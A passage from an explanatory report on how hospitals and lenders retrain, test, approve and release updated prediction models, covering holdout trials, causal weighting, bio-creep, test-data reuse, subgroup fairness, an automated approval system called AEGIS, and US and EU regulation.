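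A hospital can instead calculate every score and randomly withhold some alerts. Outcomes among flagged patients whose alerts were withheld show the risk without an alert, and comparing them with outcomes among the other flagged patients shows how much alerts help. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 23.1% to 18.6% would need about 1,300 patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole wards or hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

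Some hospitals have compared patients with and without alerts but did not randomise them, so other differences between the groups could affect the result. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes one such study of 2,740 patients in four units, in which the software generated alerts for everyone but sent them for only one group.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* estimated the effect of alerts without withholding any. It compared patients whose Epic scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. But the method reveals little about the effect on patients far above the threshold, who are in the greatest danger.

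### Recording treatments and modelling their effects

An owner who doesn't want to withhold the model can try to estimate what would have happened without it. This requires the hospital to record which patients had an alert, whether staff acted on it, and what treatment they gave. Vaid and colleagues recommend starting these records immediately, because otherwise nobody can later tell which outcomes the model affected.

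One simple way to use these records is to drop every patient whose treatment changed, but this removes many of the high-risk cases that the model most needs to learn from. When an input marking these patients was added instead, the simulated models relied too heavily on it. Neither method fully restored specificity in the mortality simulation.

Causal methods model the treatment decision as well as the outcome. Inverse probability weighting, for example, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their condition. Suppose a model flags 500 severely ill patients with an untreated risk of 50% and 500 mildly ill patients with an untreated risk of 30%. Doctors treat 90% of the severely ill patients and 50% of the mildly ill ones.

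| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Their complications | 25 | 75 | 100 (33%) |
| Weight | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted complications | 250 | 150 | 400 (40%) |

The raw rate among untreated patients is only 33% because doctors mostly left the milder cases untreated. Weighting recovers the correct 40%, but it counts each of the 50 severely ill, untreated patients as ten, so a few chance outcomes could change the estimate considerably. If severity is missing from the records, the analyst can't calculate the weights and is left with 33%. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated patients to weight.

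Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's risk under each treatment option, ideally using data from randomised trials. For the patients in the opening example, such a model could predict a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it, so retraining would not hide the benefit of treating them.

Another option, which Liley and colleagues call successive adjuvancy, is to keep using the old version and add the new one to it. In the opening example, the old version would keep flagging the patients and the new version would correctly estimate their remaining risk as 20%. Staff could then decide whether to do more for them. But the hospital has to maintain and keep acting on every earlier version, and in some simulations the predictions became chaotic.

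### Whether to withhold a useful model

The strongest objection to a holdout group is that some patients are harmed so that others can have better predictions later. Doctors have a duty to the patient in front of them, and a patient at high risk would probably want the alert. The objection is weaker before anyone knows whether the model helps, because an unnecessary alert can also lead to harmful treatment.

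Retraining without a holdout group can harm more people than retraining with one. In the opening example, naive retraining causes an average of 100 extra complications a year among 1,000 patients. If the hospital withheld the model from 5% of the patients and retrained only on that group's outcomes, there would be about 10 extra complications a year. Leaving the first model unchanged would cause none, but only while the untreated risk stayed the same.

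The case for withholding alerts depends on how much the owner needs to retrain and whether treatment records could provide the same information. A hospital can limit the harm by withholding alerts only near the threshold, where their benefit is least certain, though the results may not apply to sicker patients. It can also stop withholding alerts once their benefit is clear. If a group of hospitals cannot introduce a model everywhere at once, it can randomise the order in which they start. The hospitals still waiting then supply data on outcomes without the model, and no patient loses an alert that the hospital was ready to give.

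## Testing, approving and releasing an updated model

An updated model can do well on past data and still fail in use, for example because a live input arrives late or staff misread its new scores. Owners therefore test an update in several steps before everyone relies on it. Each step can catch different faults but also keeps the old version in use longer.

### One update from training to full use

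Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, and 6% of them (120) develop kidney injury. Staff learn of each case within days. The existing prediction model has become less accurate, so the hospital's analysts have retrained it.

Before training, the analysts set aside the records of the newest two months, which cover 4,000 patients and 240 cases, to test the updated model. Nobody may use these records to choose inputs or settings. A random sample of all past records would come mostly from earlier months, so it would be a weaker test of how the model works now. However, setting aside the newest records means the analysts can't train the model on the most relevant data. They could refit it on all the records after it passes, but the hospital would then release a version that nobody has tested.

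The analysts then run both versions on the locked records. The two versions tend to make errors on the same patients, so the analysts can estimate the difference in AUC more precisely than either AUC alone. If both AUCs are about 0.80 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008. If the versions are equally good, the analysts need about 225 cases, or two months of patients, for an 80% chance of showing that the new version's AUC is at most 0.02 lower. For a limit of 0.01, they need about 900 cases, or seven and a half months. They should also compare calibration and count the negative flips.

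Subgroup checks have much less data. A group that makes up a tenth of patients has about 24 cases in the locked records, far fewer than the 100 required by the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, so the check would detect only a large loss of performance.

During silent running, also called shadow deployment, the new version scores current patients while staff see only the old version's predictions. This can reveal faults that don't appear in tests on stored records. For example, a record may include a laboratory result that reached the system hours after the model needed it. A few days are enough to notice a missing input or twice the expected number of alerts, but a month provides only 120 cases for measuring accuracy.

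Arora, Nethi and colleagues (2019), in *Isthmus*, describe a platform for running models at Parkland Hospital in Dallas, where data scientists and clinicians test each model silently before it goes live. One model predicts whether a trauma patient will die within 48 hours. In its first month of live use, doctors compared its scores with their own judgement but did not yet rely on them. The model scored 134 patients and correctly predicted all four deaths. With so few deaths, the 95% interval for the share of deaths it can predict runs from 40% to 100%, so a month was long enough to show that the software worked but too short to establish how accurate the model was.

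A staged release starts with one ward, or a small share of patients, to show how staff respond to the new predictions. Davis and colleagues point out that users can notice problems unrelated to accuracy, such as a workflow change that affects how predictions reach them. If the first ward has 200 patients a month and a tenth of them trigger an alert, staff will see about 20 alerts in a month, enough to reveal only obvious problems. Choosing the first wards at random makes the comparison with other wards fairer, but detecting a modest effect on deaths would take far more patients.

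Rollback means returning to the old version if something goes wrong. The hospital has to keep the old version and its inputs working, and should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback. On Isthmus, staff can switch versions by editing a configuration file. But rollback cannot undo treatment decisions already made, and the old version may be unsafe if the model was retrained because of a recent shift.

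| Step | What it can catch | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Test on locked recent data | Overfitting, poor results for current patients | 2 months of patients |
| Comparison with the live version | Clear losses of AUC or calibration, new errors | Days |
| Subgroup checks | Large losses in sizeable groups | Days, or 8 months to collect 100 cases in a tenth of patients |
| Silent running | Missing or late inputs, unexpected numbers of alerts | 1 month |
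| Release in one ward | Problems in how staff use the predictions | 1 month |
| Rollback | Limits the harm from faults that the other steps missed | Minutes to hours if the old version is still running |

The newest training records are at least four months old when the update reaches every ward. A lender that waits 12 months for outcomes would have test data more than a year old, and after a month of silent running it would have to wait another year to measure the model's accuracy over that month.

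### How small losses add up

If a hospital approves any version whose AUC is at most 0.01 below that of the version in use, ten approvals can reduce the AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

The risk of a wrong approval grows with the number of bad updates tested. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that should fail, ten bad updates have about a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong approval.

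Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in predictive models in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They note that a company may propose a worse version with good intentions, for example to make the model cheaper or use fewer inputs. It may also do so for commercial reasons, since competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

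The simulated models had two measures of performance: sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. The simulations compared these policies:

- **Latest version:** compare each update with the version in use.
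- **Fixed reference:** compare each update with the first approved version.
- **Error budget:** compare each update with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds.
- **No testing:** approve everything.
- **Locked model:** approve nothing after the first version.

Each test uses part of the error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. An owner who tests one update per round and divides the budget evenly can accept only about a 1.3% chance of a wrong approval in each test, instead of the usual 5%.

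In the first simulation, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between versions. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. In the third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. The table shows sensitivity.

| Policy | Worsening proposals, final version | Rising and falling proposals, final version | Growing data, average over time |
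|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Fixed reference | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| No testing | not shown | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Locked model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the latest version allowed sensitivity to fall by 0.07, and using a fixed reference prevented most of that loss. In the second, the fixed reference let the model lose most of its earlier gains, because new versions only had to be acceptable compared with the weak first model. The error budget avoided both problems, but it delayed good updates until there was enough evidence to approve them, as the last column shows. Even with this delay, it did far better than the locked model.

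These results assume that the patient population stays the same. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing, so a bad version could look better for a while. The error-budget policy had an average sensitivity of 0.687 there, compared with 0.712 for the locked model. This limitation is serious because owners usually want to update a model when the population or the meaning of its inputs has changed. Feng and colleagues also found that no policy they tested could control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

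### Reusing the same test data

Reusing test data is a second source of creeping loss. If developers test every update on the same locked records, they gradually learn which changes pass, even if they are told only "approved" or "not approved". Some of those changes fit chance patterns in the records and will not help future patients.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, measured this effect in a simulation. Four of the researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their simulated developer started with the best possible model and tested 50 harmful changes on the same 100 cases. Each test had a 10% chance of passing a bad update, and at least one bad update passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025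 on average.

A simple correction makes every test stricter, but the tests soon become too strict. Each proposed update can depend on whether earlier ones passed, so there are 32,767 possible tests over a sequence of 15 updates. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them leaves 0.0003% for each.

The paper offers less severe corrections. When an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. The calculation also accounts for how similar successive versions are, since similar versions tend to pass or fail together. The most effective method requires the developer to describe the planned updates in advance, and is less strict when the actual versions resemble the planned ones. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, this method approved 5.5 updates on average and reached an AUC of 0.80, while the simple correction approved two and reached 0.75. On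 intensive-care records, for a model that predicts sudden low blood pressure, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller.

All these corrections assume that the test records still represent current patients. After a shift they may not, and passing the test then shows only that an update would have worked in the past. Collecting new test records for each update solves both problems, but the hospital in the example would need another two months of patients each time.

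### Fairness after an update

An update that improves overall performance may not improve it for every group. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied this using 1.74 million operations in US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained random forests on the 2013 operations, without race as an input, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days.

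The ADWIN detector monitored calibration across all patients. When calibration got worse, a testing procedure chose between keeping the model and recalibrating it in one of three ways. Over ten years, this process recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The researchers then compared the updated models with the unchanged ones, for Black and White patients and for women and men. Accuracy here means the share of patients a model classifies correctly at a fixed risk threshold.

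| Gap between groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap still widened |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | No clear difference |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

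Calibration by race was mostly stable with or without updates.

A gap can narrow because predictions get worse for one group. In the last row, this happened without updates, as predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about as good as before. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap ended up larger than it would have been without updates. Rejecting the updates for that reason would have left men with worse predictions without benefiting women.

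Accuracy can also mislead when an outcome is rare. A model that never predicted death after surgery would be correct for 99% of patients. At the start of the study, all three models were more accurate for women than for men, but the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of cases among women. The readmission model's sensitivity was 0.14 lower for women.

Davis and colleagues suggest that the pneumonia model's uneven benefits were related to men making up 91% of the cases. Every recalibration also applied the same correction to all patients, so it could not fix a change that affected only one group.

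The study was exploratory and did not adjust for its many comparisons. Even in this national system, some groups had few events. Women had about 3,700 operations each quarter, which would mean roughly 36 deaths at the overall death rate of about 1%. Observing 100 deaths would take more than eight months. The owner of a smaller system would have to keep checking subgroups long after releasing an update.

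### Automating the decision with AEGIS

A hospital with many models can't easily hold a committee meeting for every update. In *AEGIS* (October 2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues propose software that makes a preliminary decision using rules fixed in advance. In each round, the software takes in a new batch of cases with known outcomes and retrains the model. It tests the new version on a fixed set of records kept out of the training data. It also checks the live version on the newest batch, which then joins the training data for the next round.

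The software makes one of four decisions about the new version and can separately raise an alarm about the live version. The table gives the main conditions in the sepsis test. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of 34 inputs.

| Output | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 |
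| Conditional approval | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, so the new version needs closer monitoring |
| Approve | The new version passes all the checks |
| Alarm about the live version | It performs badly on the newest batch, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

If the new version is approved while an alarm is active, the hospital should switch soon because the old version may be failing. The most dangerous result is an alarm when the new version has been rejected, because neither version is safe to use.

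The sepsis test used records of intensive-care patients. The software approved the first six versions, all trained on ordinary data from one hospital. The researchers then introduced problems designed to produce each of the other outputs. Data from another hospital led to conditional approval, for example, and a version with a sensitivity of 0.702 went to clinical review. In the last round, they corrupted 25,000 records. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and the software rejected the new version and raised an alarm. The AUC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 at the start, so a rule based only on AUC would probably have approved a model that missed more than half of the sepsis cases.

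The software's decision in the round after the clinical review looks questionable. It approved a new version whose sensitivity was even lower, at 0.697, and raised an alarm about the live version. Afdideh and colleagues report that without the alarm component, this version would have gone to clinical review. The alarm therefore made approval easier even though the incoming data were highly unusual.

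The researchers designed those problems to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as intended but not how well the software detects natural shifts. A better test compared batches of patients from the original hospital with batches from the other one. With 100 patients per batch, every batch from the other hospital had a higher drift score than every batch from the original one, but none reached the 0.30 threshold. The score reached the threshold in 11% of the other hospital's batches of 200 patients and in all of its batches of 500, which a small hospital might need months to collect. None of the 100 batches from the original hospital caused a false alarm, though the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent.

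The brain-tumour test used a neural network that outlines tumours in scans. The score measures the overlap between its outline and an expert's, with 1 for a perfect match. The software rejected any version that scored below 0.676 or below the last approved version. It rejected the first two versions, approved the next five as the score rose to 0.742, and rejected the last five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

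The rejected versions may have been better for new patients. Four of the last five scored 0.90 to 0.93 on the newest batches, higher than any earlier version scored on its own newest batch. The batches differed, so these scores don't prove that the rejected versions were better. But a fixed test set can't show which version is better for new patients if they no longer resemble the patients in it.

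The same test also shows how small losses can add up across versions. If the rules had allowed each version to score about 0.019 less than the last approved one, the software would have approved all five rejected versions. The score would have fallen by 0.044, from 0.742 to 0.698, and still stayed above the fixed minimum of 0.676.

The drift score can detect only covariate shift, and only in one input at a time, so it would miss the earlier example's change, in which fever came to signal less danger. The fixed test set could make the wrong version look better, because its outcomes date from when fever signalled more danger. Poor results on the newest batch might still reveal the problem. Afdideh and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and leave the detection of concept shift to future work.

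### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA traditionally authorised locked models and reviewed significant changes separately. It now also accepts a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, though other changes may still need one.

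A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a manufacturer might plan to recalibrate a sepsis model every year and release the updated model only if its sensitivity on new patients stays above a stated minimum. Such a plan would be less useful after an unforeseen event like a pandemic, when the model might need new inputs.

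The guidance therefore favours planned updates over locked models, but only for changes the manufacturer can specify in advance. The guidance is not binding. According to Afdideh and colleagues, most devices on the market are still locked after authorisation.

The FDA may also come to accept shadow deployment as evidence that a generative AI device works. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an FDA paper from August 2026 includes it among the possible ways to confirm this. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which does not set policy.

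### The EU AI Act

EU law requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements, and to be assessed again after a "substantial modification". Afdideh and colleagues explain that Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. In principle, the Act therefore favours planned updates too.

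The rules are less clear for medical models. The Medical Devices Regulation is still the main law, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's plans. A manufacturer has to satisfy both laws and often can't be sure which changes count as substantial. This uncertainty gives manufacturers a reason to keep a model locked.

These parts of the AI Act do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and access to essential services, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Credit scoring of individuals belongs to this group. Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for the rules on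 AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 111(2) also exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. An owner who wants to avoid the rules may therefore put off a major update, even if the old model has become less accurate.

### US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the model risk guidance that American banks had followed since 2011. They expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The new guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk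 Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, but it covers other AI models, which would include an ordinary default model.

The guidance is much less strict than a licensing system. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. Banks should adapt their controls to their size and to the complexity and risk of their models.

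The guidance therefore requires neither locked models nor planned updates. A bank can approve a small recalibration quickly and test a new model more thoroughly. It can also leave an outdated model in place. Any delay in approving an update is likely to come from the bank's own committees.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Critics of slow approval argue that it treats the existing model as safe when that model may be getting worse. The lender in the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a month, and after six months its old model has an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher than a new version would have. If approval takes three months, the lender makes about 360 avoidable errors while it waits. Retraining itself costs as much as 360 errors, so the delay doubles the cost of the update.

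Approving every version immediately gave the best results in the simulation with growing data in Feng and colleagues' 2019 paper, which supports this criticism. But the developer in that simulation mostly proposed improvements. When the quality of proposals rose and fell, approving everything did much worse than the error budget.

Regulators may also fail to notice the harm that outdated models cause. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. A gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so manufacturers don't have to report it there. If an update harms a patient, the hospital can report the event and link it to the new version. Harm from an outdated model is spread over many slightly wrong predictions and may not appear in any report.

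An owner can shorten the wait without dropping any tests. The hospital in the example could prepare its test records and rollback system before it needs an update, and start silent running while analysts are still checking subgroups. It could also give a temporary intercept correction a shorter review than a full refit, because the correction changes only one number.
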